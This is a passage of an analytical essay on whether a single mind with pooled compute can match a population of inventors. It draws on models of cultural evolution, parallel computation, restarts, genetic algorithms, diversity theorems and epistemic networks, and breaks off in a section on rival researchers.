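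### More ideas than anyone can test

Developing ideas may be harder than thinking of them. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares invention to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. A station with 40 varieties has 780 possible pairs, and one with 80 has 3,160. As varieties are added, the possible crosses soon outnumber the plots available to grow them. Weitzman argues that growth is ultimately limited mostly by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

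If innovation depends on testing ideas, a larger population helps to the extent that it can test more of them. Whether one mind could replace that population depends on the kind of test. Checking a proof takes only compute, so a mind with the compute of a thousand mathematicians could check as many proofs as they could. A field trial also takes land and a growing season. More compute might help a plant breeder choose better crosses to plant, but the breeder would still need as many plots for each cross tested.

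### Keeping what people have invented

A group can lose an invention even if everyone copies perfectly. If only three people know how to build a certain boat and all three drown, nobody is left to teach the next builder. Larger groups have more people who know each skill, so an accident is less likely to wipe it out.

In the model in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023), a larger population gains tools faster and is less likely to lose each one. Each person invents 0.001 tools per time step, and on average a tenth of these catch on, so a group of N people gains 0.0001 · N tools per step. Each established tool has a 0.002/N chance of disappearing per step, so doubling the population halves that chance. Losses also become more likely as the number of tools grows, because people can remember only so much.

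The number of tools settles where gains equal losses. For small groups, that is about 0.05 · N², or 5 tools for 10 people and 20 for 20 people. Doubling the group quadruples its toolkit. One factor of two comes from having more inventors and the other from having more people to remember each tool. If inventions doubled but only the original ten people remembered them, the group would have about 10 tools instead of 20.

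A mind with reliable backups does not need extra people to remember its tools. Suppose it invents at the same rate as ten people and never loses a tool. After 500,000 steps, the length of the simulations, it would have about 500 tools. A group of ten people, who can lose tools, would have about 5, and a group of 100 averages about 350. In this model, perfect memory adds more tools than a tenfold increase in population does.

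Memory limits also explain why large groups gain less from growing. Going from 10,000 people to 20,000 raises the number of tools only from 6,630 to 7,850. A population can reduce this problem by dividing into guilds, each with its own tools, and above about 800 people ten guilds hold more tools in total than one undivided group. But each guild can lose its tools as easily as a small society can. In the simulations, a guild of ten people fluctuated between 12 tools and none, while a guild of 1,000 never fell below 2,766. One mind could also divide its knowledge among specialised parts, but it could keep a copy of each part elsewhere, so it would not face this trade-off.

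Better copying can also make up for a small population. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) put accurate transmission at the centre of cumulative culture. Digital storage is an extreme case, since a copy of a file is normally identical to the original.

People, like backups, protect knowledge only if they can't all fail together. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) measures this with the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population in which everyone is equally likely to be copied and variety is lost by chance at the same rate as in the real one. If a thousand people all learn from one person in each generation, their effective size is 1. Effective size also depends on past population size. A population of 1,000 that fell to 10 people ten generations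 ago has an effective size of only about 92. If one learner in ten invents a new variant, that population should have about 41 variants of a trait, while a stable population of 500 should have about 223.

By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of an AI system that all update from one file every night don't protect against damage to that file, because every copy will have the damaged version by morning. An older version that nobody can overwrite would offer better protection.

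### Geniuses and butterflies

People in a large society also have to hear about an invention before they can use it. Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, defines an innovation as a useful novelty that has spread through a group, and argues that innovation depends more on how well people are connected than on how inventive they are. He later illustrated the argument with two imaginary populations, geniuses and butterflies, which Farnam Street's *Being Smart is Not Enough* retells. Each genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in their lifetime but only one friend to learn from, while each butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. In both populations, a person learns the invention half the time from a friend who knows it.

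The share p of the population that ends up with the invention satisfies

p = e + (1 − e) · [1 − (1 − p/2)^k]

where e is the chance of inventing it alone and k is the number of friends. The expression in square brackets is the chance of learning it from at least one friend. For the geniuses, e is 0.1 and k is 1, so the equation becomes p = 0.1 + 0.45p. The solution is p = 0.1/0.55, or about 18%.

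For the butterflies, e (the chance of inventing it alone) is 0.001 and k (the number of friends) is 10. Starting with the 0.1% who invent it alone and putting each answer back into the equation gives 0.6%, then 3%, 14%, 52%, 95% and eventually 99.9%. The invention spreads widely because each butterfly who knows it passes it to about five others at first. A genius passes it to about half a person on average, so it soon stops spreading. Giving each genius a second friend would raise the share of geniuses who have the invention from 18% to 48%.

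The result measures how many people have the invention, not how many inventions a population makes. Somebody in a group of 100 geniuses will almost certainly invent it, but the chance is only about 10% in a group of 100 butterflies, and if none of them does, there is no invention for them to learn from their friends. The example avoids this problem because both populations are very large.

When one of a single mind's attempts succeeds, the result is in shared memory and every later attempt can use it, so the invention does not need to spread through a population. The mind would combine the inventiveness of Henrich's geniuses with better communication than his butterflies have. Henrich's argument is therefore a good reason to connect human inventors, but not a reason to prefer many inventors to one equally capable mind.

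### How many people each learner can see

Kobayashi and Aoki (2012), in *Innovativeness, population size and cumulative cultural evolution*, simulated a version of Henrich's model in which learners could copy only the best of a limited number of acquaintances. When the acquaintances were few compared with the population, a change in the innovation rate, meaning the chance that a learner surpasses the person they copy, affected skill more than a proportional change in population size. This is plausible because most learners never see the best work of the people added to a larger population.

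Kobayashi and Aoki's result is compatible with Henrich's story of the butterflies. Henrich compares the effect of inventiveness with that of the number of contacts, while Kobayashi and Aoki compare inventiveness with population size when contacts are scarce. Together they suggest that adding people to a poorly connected society is an inefficient way to make it more innovative. A single mind that can see all of its own attempts doesn't have this limit, so extra attempts would help it more than extra people would help such a society.

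Kobayashi and Aoki also replaced Henrich's separate generations with overlapping ones, in which individuals are born and die one at a time. For large populations, this made the effect of population size much stronger than in Henrich's model, probably because a learner can build on an improvement that somebody made moments earlier, as the solitary net-maker does when she makes one attempt after another.

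A few contacts may be enough for some kinds of learning. In simulations by Fogarty and colleagues, learners who drew their skills from two people accumulated far more culture than those who learned from one, but learning from more than two added little. These learners could take a different skill from each person, so they did not have to find a single best performer.

Contact between groups can have a much larger effect when inventions combine. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) presents a model in which major inventions can join in pairs to make further tools. A single population of 50 people ends up with about 40,000 tools, while two isolated populations of 25 have about 8,000 between them. Both cases have the same number of people, and hence the same total amount of thinking. This contradicts the strong claim, but it favours putting all the compute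 into one connected mind. In the smaller populations, an occasional migrant sets off a burst of new combinations that gradually disappear, while frequent migration permanently raises the number of tools.

The figure of 40,000 exaggerates the benefit of contact because it counts every combination as useful. The model also leaves out the loss of variety that Muthukrishna and Henrich expect from too much contact. That loss would reduce the united population's advantage.

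## Can one machine run a population inside itself?

How easily one mind can replace a population depends on the model of invention, but a more general argument for the weak claim needs no such model. If a computer can simulate every member of a population and every message between them, it will invent whatever they would have invented.

### Taking turns

Suppose 1,000 processors take 1,000 steps each and send one another messages along the way. A single processor can do the same work if it has enough memory to store the state of all 1,000. It loads the state of one processor, carries out one step, saves the result and moves on to the next. It delivers messages only after it has carried out one step for every processor, so none arrives early. After 1,000 of these rounds, it has taken a million steps, plus some bookkeeping, and has the same results the 1,000 processors would have produced.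 In general, one processor can do in about N·T steps what N processors can do in T steps.

Running N minds on one machine takes about the same total compute as running them on N separate machines. A single processor takes N times as long unless it is N times as fast, but this doesn't affect the weak claim, which is about compute rather than elapsed time. The argument assumes that a computer could reproduce what human brains do, and it covers only the thinking involved in invention, since a simulated plant breeder, for example, would still need a real field.

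The reverse does not work, because a step may need the result of the step before it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much compute as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles.

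A large family of problems, called P-complete, seem to resist division in this way. A typical one is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, where each gate takes its inputs from earlier gates. Working through the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows how to skip ahead. A fast parallel method for any one P-complete problem would lead to one for every problem that a single processor can solve in reasonable time, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

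If they are right, the strong claim fails for these problems. A thousand processors taking 1,000 steps each have the same total compute as one processor taking a million, but they can't finish a calculation in which each of a million steps depends on the last. Guessing the intermediate results in parallel would take exponentially many processors. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may still handle most cases that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. But they cite an experiment on a simulated humanoid learning to move, in which an eight-layer neural network outperformed a four-layer network sixteen times as wide.

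### Independent tries by one searcher

A population may do well simply because its members search independently, so one member's bad luck does not hold up the others. A single searcher can get the same benefit by starting again.

A randomised method that finishes in 1 step half the time and in 1,000 steps otherwise takes 500.5 steps on average. A searcher who restarts it whenever the first step fails needs an average of two one-step tries, or 2 steps in total.

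A group that starts together, never restarts and stops as soon as anyone finishes would do worse. The best size is 13, and the members together use about 14.6 steps on average. About half of them usually finish in the first step, although one would have been enough.

Restarting helps only if running times vary a lot. If the method takes 400 or 600 steps with equal probability, one run averages 500 steps, but a searcher who restarts every run that is unfinished after 400 steps averages 800. Luby and colleagues proved in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is the best policy for a searcher who knows the distribution of running times. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) reports that programs for solving logical puzzles now use the group's techniques.

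Luby and colleagues devised a schedule of cutoffs for a searcher who does not know the distribution. If the best policy takes t steps on average, the schedule takes at most on the order of t log t, according to *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025). The searcher can also pause a slow run instead of abandoning it, start several others, and give each a step in turn.

Restarts don't help if the method is wrong for the problem, because every new run fails for the same reason. In 1997, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg proposed a remedy borrowed from finance. A machine that can't tell which method will work can divide its time among several, much as an investor buys several shares when unsure which will do well.

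Suppose two methods each solve half of all problems in 10 steps and the other half in 10,000, and the problems that are slow for one method are quick for the other. Either method alone averages 5,005 steps. A machine that alternates between them one step at a time always finishes in 19 or 20 steps.

Real methods rarely complement each other so neatly, but the gain does not require it. A patent on the idea, Huberman and Lukose's *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, describes mixes that beat each of their component methods on both average time and variability. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, Gomes and Selman (1997) evaluated such mixes on hard search problems and found conditions under which a mix has a dramatic advantage over the best traditional methods. The methods in a mix can run on many processors or take turns on one.

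A society whose members have different training gets a similar benefit, since a problem that can't be solved with one approach may be easy with another. One machine can get this benefit too, but only if somebody gives it both approaches or it can devise the second one itself.

### Populations in one memory

Restarts and mixes keep the tries separate, but a genetic algorithm also combines them. This kind of evolutionary algorithm makes some of its offspring by recombination, taking part of a solution from one parent and the rest from another. Its population is a list in the memory of one program.

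*Real Royal Road Functions* (Jansen and Wegener, 2001) gave the first proof that recombination can make an exponential difference. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) explains a simple version, in which a solution is a row of n switches. If at most two-thirds of the switches are on, the score rises with the number that are on, and among rows with the same number on, a longer unbroken run of them scores higher. If more than two-thirds are on, the score is zero, unless every switch is on, which gives the highest score.

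With 30 switches, programs reach rows with 20 neighbouring switches on. A program that uses only mutation, meaning random flips, then has to flip exactly the other ten in a single step, which has about a one in a million billion chance per attempt.

Recombination makes this step easy. One row has the first 20 switches on, and another has the last 20 on. Combining the first half of one with the second half of the other gives a row with all 30 on. With typical settings, the expected number of rows the program has to score grows no faster than n⁴. Programs that use only mutation almost certainly need to score exponentially many, however large their populations. Both kinds of program spend their compute on making and scoring rows, so the same compute can lead to very different results depending on how the program uses it, which is strong evidence against the strong claim.

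It also supports the weak claim, because one program does all the combining. Muthukrishna and Henrich count recombination among the main sources of new ideas in a collective brain, but here recombination requires only several stored designs, not several minds.

The proof relies on a rule supplied by the programmer. When scores tie, the program first deletes the row with the most duplicates. Otherwise copies of one row might fill the population, and combining two identical parents produces nothing new. *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) points out that both the functions and the rule's way of enforcing variety are artificial. It proves that, without such a rule, ordinary genetic algorithms can still outperform mutation alone, though on an easy problem where there is much less to gain.

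Later work has made the result look less contrived. *Real Royal Road Functions for Constant Population Size* (Storch and Wegener) constructs functions for which the population does not have to grow with the problem. *Achieving Tight Runtime Bounds on Jumpk* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2025) proves that a genetic algorithm's population becomes almost as varied as it can be on a standard problem with a gap of bad solutions. *A Many-Objective Problem Where Crossover Is Provably Indispensable* proves that recombination gives an exponential advantage to NSGA-III, a widely used program for problems with several competing goals.

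On other problems, a larger population wastes compute. *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability* (2013) gives an example equivalent to guessing the combination of a lock with four possible combinations, without remembering earlier guesses. One guesser needs 4 guesses on average. Two people guessing at the same time need an average of 32/7 (about 4.6) in total, because one guess in the last round is usually unnecessary.

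The same can happen when programs learn from their successes. In a problem called LeadingOnes, there are n switches, and the score is the number that are on before the first one that is off, so the program has to get them right in order. A program that keeps one solution and makes one offspring at a time needs on the order of n² evaluations. *A Lower Bound Analysis of Population-based Evolutionary Algorithms for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2016) proves that a program that makes many offspring per step is strictly slower, counting evaluations, once the number of offspring grows faster than n ln n/ln ln n. With fewer offspring, it is never faster by more than a constant factor.

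Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, challenge the common habit of enlarging the population whenever a program performs badly. They acknowledge that on some problems a population reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial. On others, an intermediate size works best. In the experiments reported in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, the total number of evaluations rose rapidly if the population was too small, and slowly once it exceeded about 200.

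### Variation and selection in one head

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that individual thought already works by variation and selective retention. In his account, a thinker produces many ideas, tests them mentally, and keeps the ones that pass. Campbell called the variation blind, which, according to Principia Cybernetica Web, means that the thinker doesn't know in advance which ideas will turn out right. The ideas need not be random. Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

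Under Campbell's theory, every inventor would already have something like a small population of ideas, which makes the weak claim less strange. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes two rounds of selection. Thinkers first test their "thought trials" privately, and then other people judge only the ideas they choose to share.

Simonton, the theory's most prominent defender among psychologists, measures how creative an idea is for the person who has it with the formula

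creativity = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An unusual idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores only 0.405. High scores are rare, so a thinker usually has to produce and reject many ideas to get one.

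Simonton had earlier applied Campbell's theory to finished works and predicted that a creator's success rate does not depend on how much the creator produces. If so, one person who made ten times as many attempts would have ten times as many successes, as in the simplest population models. But several studies have challenged this prediction, and Simonton now thinks that extending the theory from thoughts to finished works distorted it.

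Many critics argue that creative thinking is not blind, because experts have a fair idea of where to look. *Without Miracles* concedes that the theory is true by definition in some formulations, but argues that it can be put in a testable form. If the critics are right, a good thinker needs fewer attempts than one who searches blindly, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of how inventive a mind is.

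### Does the machine need walls?

When a program keeps a population of solutions, the population often loses its variety because copies of one good solution take over. The program then searches no better than if it had only one solution. Sudholt compares several remedies on a problem called TwoMax, where each solution is a row of switches and its score is the number that are on or the number that are off, whichever is larger. The task is to find both of the best solutions, all on and all off, which are as far apart as possible.

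An ordinary population of moderate size almost always ends up with only one of the two solutions. Banning exact duplicates does not help, because near-copies take over instead. But a program can let each offspring replace only its own parent, so the lines of descent never compete with each other. Each line is equally likely to reach either solution, so three lines all reach the same one a quarter of the time.

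The program can instead make similar members share their scores, which makes crowded regions less attractive. With this rule, a population of three finds both solutions in an expected time of the same order. Score sharing compares each member with all the others, so it relies on a shared memory. One mind can therefore stay varied without keeping its parts separate, and on this problem it does better that way.

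But separation sometimes helps. In another of Sudholt's examples, two loops of road meet at a single junction, and a program has to find a route that covers every road exactly once. When its route first reaches the junction, the program makes the wrong choice a third of the time. With m roads, the search takes on the order of m³ steps after a right choice and m⁴ after a wrong one.

The remedy is to run several copies of the program, called islands, which occasionally exchange solutions. With 729 roads, the chance that six independent islands all choose wrongly is 1 in 729, which just cancels the extra factor of 729. Adding islands barely helps if they exchange solutions too often, because the first island to reach the junction may spread its choice to the others before they make their own.

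Complete isolation can fail too. Sudholt describes a problem made of blocks that must be solved in order. Each block has two openings that look equally good at first, but one is a dead end. With 20 blocks, a single mixed population makes every choice correctly about once in a million runs. Even with 1,000 isolated populations, the chance that any succeeds is about one in a thousand.

Islands that exchange solutions about once per block almost always succeed. In each block, about half of them hit the dead end and then copy an island that chose correctly. Copying leaves many islands identical, but random changes to the later blocks make them different again before the next choice. The proof covers only enormous problems, since its conditions require more than a billion switches for just two blocks. Still, it is a clear case where a population needs both isolation and occasional exchange.

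One processor can run all the islands in turn. The hard part is choosing how often they exchange solutions, and the right interval depends on the problem.

### Is the weak claim trivial?

A machine that has to keep its parts separate may no longer count as one mind. A critic could say that if it matches a thousand inventors by simulating a thousand inventors, it still relies on a population, only one that runs inside the machine. The weak claim would then be trivial, because it would mean only that one population can match another.

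This objection is right about full simulation. A thousand simulated villagers are a population even if they all run on one chip, because each has its own goals and private memories and can learn the others' results only by talking. The turn-taking argument therefore proves that one machine is enough, but it doesn't prove that one mind is.

The objection is weaker against the other examples. A searcher who restarts works on only one try at a time. The rows in a genetic algorithm are lists of switch settings with no memories or aims of their own, and the program can read any of them at any time. In these cases one mind gets the benefits of independent tries and recombination without containing any other minds.

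Islands are a borderline case. They share a goal, and the program that runs them could compare them at every step but doesn't. It seems reasonable to classify them by whether anything in the system can read across the islands. The cook with twenty notebooks remains one person while developing each recipe separately, because the cook can open any notebook at any time. Twenty villagers can't read one another's memories, even when that would be useful. By this test, an island program is one mind if its controller can read every island and decide when they exchange solutions, and a population if nothing can read across them.

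Because of this difference, a controller can keep lines of work apart while it is too early to judge them, and merge them as soon as separation stops helping. People can change how often they meet, but they can't give each other direct access to their thoughts.

Defenders of the weak claim can also accept the objection and maintain that the claim still matters. If the machine succeeds because it makes different attempts, keeps them apart for a while and picks the best, then invention requires those steps, however many separate minds carry them out. The critic may insist that a thousand simulated villagers are still a thousand minds. If so, in cases that depend on full simulation, the reply shows only that the minds don't need separate bodies, machines or owners. That would still matter to anyone deciding whether to spread compute among many organisations or put it all in one.

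The reply that one machine can simulate a population holds only if the machine has the same variation as the population. A simulation of a thousand villagers includes a thousand different upbringings because the programmer copied them in. A machine that starts with one upbringing won't acquire the other 999 by running longer.

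## What do separate minds add beyond more attempts?

Different upbringings give people different methods, which is the best-known reason to think that separate minds add something besides more attempts. Separate minds may also agree less hastily, compete with one another, know different places, and be less likely to all fail together. The weak claim depends on whether a designer could build each of these advantages into one mind.

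### Different ways of searching

Suppose eight boxes in a row hold 10, 30, 20, 5, 60, 40, 90 and 35 coins. Ann starts at the first box. She can look one or two boxes ahead, and moves whenever she sees more coins. She moves to the box with 30 and stops, because the next two hold 20 and 5. A hundred people who search the way Ann does would all stop there. Ben looks exactly three boxes ahead. From the first box he would see 5 coins and stay, but from Ann's box he sees 60 and moves. Ben can't improve on 60, but Ann can move from there to the box with 90.

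Hong and Page (2004) simulated a larger version of this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had three different jumps of between 1 and 12 points and tried them in a fixed order until none led to a higher value, which allows 1,320 different searchers. Members of a group took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, so the group stopped only at a point where every member was stuck.

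The ten searchers with the best individual scores reached an average value of 92.56 as a group, while ten searchers picked at random reached 94.53. In one typical run, the random ten scored lower individually, averaging 85.6 against 87.1, but higher as a group.

The random group wins because the best searchers are too similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 circles. On one circle they list, the nine best searchers had five different jumps among them, and all nine used jumps of 4 and 12. Nine random searchers have, on average, about eleven of the twelve jumps among them.

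This counts against the strong claim. Ann's method has nothing left to try, so more time or more copies of herself wouldn't help. But the weak claim still holds, because a lone searcher who could look one, two or three boxes ahead would reach the 90 coins without Ben. For the circle, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that the random group of ten had all twelve jumps in nearly half of cases. One searcher with all twelve would get stuck at the same points as such a group, but would need only 12 checks to confirm it was stuck, while ten people with three jumps each would need 30.

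In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gains in problem solving to combinations of tools, not to a portfolio effect like the one Huberman and his colleagues borrowed from finance. Ann and Ben fit this description because neither could have reached the 90 coins alone. But the tools do not have to belong to different people.

### The dispute over the theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no searcher makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, that any solution short of the best can be improved by some searcher, and that one searcher has the highest average score. Under these conditions, if the pool of searchers is big enough, a large enough group drawn from it at random will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of its best individuals.

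In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that this proof does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrates it with six searchers, one for each face of a die. For the random group, she throws the die fifty times. The group almost certainly includes all six searchers, who together always find the best solution. For the group of the best, she throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best searchers. Searcher 1, the best of the six, comes up about 1,700 times, so all fifty are copies of Searcher 1. The proof assumes that fifty copies do no better than one, and one copy sometimes fails to find the best solution.

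Thompson calls this a "strikingly restrictive and artificial condition", because it rules out any sensible division of work. Ten copies of a house-painting program would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably would not. The theorem assumes that copies add nothing, so it can't settle whether they are worth less than different people.

Thompson also found that the proof fails when different solutions can have equal values. Grim and colleagues report that this gap is easy to repair, and that Page and the economist Daniel Kuehn have both published replies. Thompson also disagreed with Hong and Page about why the random groups do well. She thought randomness itself was responsible, as it is in many good algorithms. When she chose groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random group.

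Hong and Page's measure of diversity counts how many positions differ between two lists of jumps. By this measure, searchers with the jumps (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) are as diverse as possible, although they all have the same three jumps. When Grim and colleagues instead chose groups that covered as many different jumps as possible, the groups clearly outperformed random ones. This supports Hong and Page's explanation over Thompson's, but it also makes the result easier to reproduce in one mind, which only needs to cover many different jumps.

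Thompson's criticism of how people use the theorem holds up better. In a later book, Page advised employers choosing two hundred people from thousands of smart applicants to look for difference rather than simply rank them by a crude ability score. The theorem can't support this advice, because it assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each applicant. The simulation doesn't support it much either, because a searcher who does well on one random circle is just lucky and will do no better than anyone else on the next.

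Grim and colleagues made skill possible by giving nearby points similar values. They set random values only every few points and drew straight lines between them. Once these gaps averaged more than about four points, the nine best searchers beat the nine random ones, though only slightly. With gaps of six, the scores were 0.760 and 0.756 out of a maximum of 1. Random groups came out ahead again when the searchers could choose from a wider range of jumps, and also did better when all members searched at once and continued from the best result.

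The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson from Hong and Page, that the best team isn't by definition made up of the best individuals. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that their theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases, but thinks "baton-passing", in which one person continues where another got stuck, helps explain gradual improvement in real societies.

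One mind with several methods can switch to another when the first gets stuck, but acquiring those methods is difficult. Hong and Page's searchers can't learn, and their jumps are simple enough to list. But a chemist and a farmer may notice different things about a problem, and neither could write down everything the other would need to know. A designer could get a similar effect by training parts of one system on different material, but would have to guess which differences will be useful.

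### Agreeing slowly

Groups can also fail by agreeing too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a community of researchers can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though they take longer to agree.

In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that everyone knows cures half of patients and a new one that cures either 50.1% or 49.9%. In fact the new drug is better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in it. In each round, she gives a thousand patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. She learns nothing new from the old drug's results. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, nobody collects more evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent.

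When doctors testing a new drug all see each other's results, one unlucky batch of results can turn everyone against the drug at once. If each doctor sees only the results of two neighbours in a ring, those results spread slowly. Some doctors keep testing the drug, and their later results can persuade the others to try it again.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this advantage holds only for hard problems. With ten doctors, it falls below two percentage points if the new drug cures 51% of patients, and disappears at 52.5%. It also shrinks when there are more doctors or each treats more patients per round. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original cure rates, the fully connected community is right 99.12% of the time after an average of 20 rounds. The ring is right 100% of the time, to the nearest hundredth of a percent, but takes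 1,977 rounds.

The connected doctors treat about 2 million patients on average, and those in the ring treat about 198 million. A single learner could do better than either group by testing the new drug on a fixed number of patients, whatever the early results, and then checking whether it cured more than half. With 2 million patients, this learner would be wrong about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the connected doctors. With 5.6 million, less than 3% of the number the ring needs, the learner would be wrong about one time in a million.

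The doctors do worse because they stop testing a drug as soon as they think it is inferior. Isolation helps only by delaying when some of them learn what the others think. Rosenstock and colleagues similarly recommend stubborn or exploratory researchers, or higher standards of evidence, over less communication. They also discuss a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight learners sometimes try the option that looks worse. The ring earned more than the connected group when learners did this 5% of the time, but less when they did it 35% of the time.

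The comparison favors the single learner by assuming it knows that the drugs differ by a tenth of a percentage point and can plan the trial accordingly. Real researchers rarely know how large a difference to look for, or whether an unpromising idea deserves another year or another decade. Some variety in how long people persist is a reasonable hedge against this uncertainty, but one mind could hedge the same way by giving its projects different deadlines.

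*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors known to help groups solve problems do so by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer. These factors include sparse contact, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits. Separateness itself is therefore less likely to be essential, because a designer can slow down agreement in other ways.

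### Good rules for one and for many

A doctor's colleagues could learn from her prescribing the drug she thinks is worse, but it is awkward to tell her to do so. In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), the philosophers Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks generalized this conflict, arguing that a group can be irrational even when its members are rational, and vice versa.

A doctor might always use the drug she was trained on unless other people's results favour a different one. This is a poor rule if she works alone, because she never tests anything else. But two such doctors trained on different drugs will test both without meaning to, and with enough patients both will probably settle on the better one. A rule can also work well alone but badly in a group. A doctor who tests new drugs only if nobody else is available to do it will learn a lot on her own, but in a clinic with ten such doctors, nobody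 will test them because each leaves it to the others.

Groups can go wrong even when everyone is trying to get the right answer. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes a standard example from economics, the information cascade. People take turns drawing a few marbles from a bag in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. They hear the earlier announcements but do not see the marbles others drew.

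Suppose a bag of marbles is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. People take turns drawing a marble three times, putting it back each time, and then announcing which color they think is more common. If the bag is mostly blue, the first person still sees mostly red about 26% of the time and announces red. The second person should then also say red unless all three of her marbles are blue, and the same goes for the next three people if everyone before them has said red. When the bag is mostly blue, the first five all say red about 6% of the time. After that, even somebody who draws three blues should say red. Everyone afterwards says red whatever they draw, so more people add no information.

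If people ignored the others and announced only what their own marbles suggested, each would be right 74% of the time, but the majority of a hundred such people would almost certainly be right. Zollman reports that in laboratory versions, groups waste information much as the theory predicts, and some people help those who announce after them by trusting their own draw.

One mind avoids the problem because its parts can share which marbles they drew as well as what they guessed. With 300 draws in one memory, it would almost never mistake the colour. A designer who controls the whole system can also choose whatever rules work best for the whole, so the independence thesis is no reason to prefer many minds. It is a reason not to build a group by copying a good lone thinker. A thousand copies that each drop an idea as soon as it looks second-best will behave like Zollman's doctors, however sensible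 each copy is.

### When a leading scientist dies

People retire or die, and their successors do not have to defend the same views. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths win mainly because their opponents die out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by following the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and comparing them with similar areas whose leading scientists lived.

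After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published a little over 8% more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. Most of these outsiders came from other fields and had not been established competitors of the scientist.

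Few of the scientists had been able to block outsiders by controlling grants or journals. It seems more likely that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a recognised leader. But outsiders still tended to avoid areas where the leader's collaborators were close-knit or controlled the resources.

The comparison with similar areas makes this good evidence that the deaths caused the change. It is weaker evidence that the areas made faster progress overall, because citations measure attention and the areas also lost the work the dead scientists would have done.

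A designer could imitate a death by wiping a system's conclusions and letting it start again from the raw data. This has a clear advantage over a real death, because the designer can archive the old conclusions and restore them if the fresh start goes badly. In Henrich's model, by contrast, losing the best result can undo dozens of steps of progress.

But a reset would copy only half of what Azoulay and his co-authors observed. The leader's death removed a deterrent, and then people with different backgrounds entered the field. A system that forgets its conclusions but keeps its methods and training may reach the same conclusions again. To get the benefit of outsiders, the designer would have to restart it with different training or bring in another system. The outsiders were already separate minds before the leader died, but they didn't help the field while they stayed away, so a population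 can have a thousand separate minds and still work on only one person's ideas.

### Knowledge of particular places

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central planner can collect all of it. A potter, for example, knows which clay from the local riverbank cracks in the kiln. A thousand potters on different rivers each know such things about their own clay, and some of this knowledge could lead to a better pot.

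More compute can't replace this knowledge, just as it can't replace a plant breeder's field trials. One mind would still have to observe a thousand riverbanks, but it might not need a thousand minds to do so. It could put a camera and a small kiln on each bank and store all the results in one memory.

That works as long as the results are easy to send. If each site produces far more data than it can send, it has to decide for itself what matters and pass on a summary. The sites then make up a population. A designer who starts with one mind therefore has to divide it, even if all its parts share an owner and a goal.

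People also keep some knowledge to themselves. A potter who expects a rival to copy her glaze may use it without describing it. A planner can offer to pay for the recipe, but only after learning that it exists. One mind with its own kilns does not have this problem, although it can't learn the secrets of other potters.

### Rivals

Competition can spread researchers across different methods. Suppose ten scientists are trying to solve a problem, and each can work on one of two methods. There is a 60% chance that only the first method can solve it, a 30% chance that only the second can, and a 10% chance that neither can. One scientist is enough to find the solution if the method works. If all ten choose the first method, they have a 60% chance of success. If at least one works on each method, the chance is 90%.

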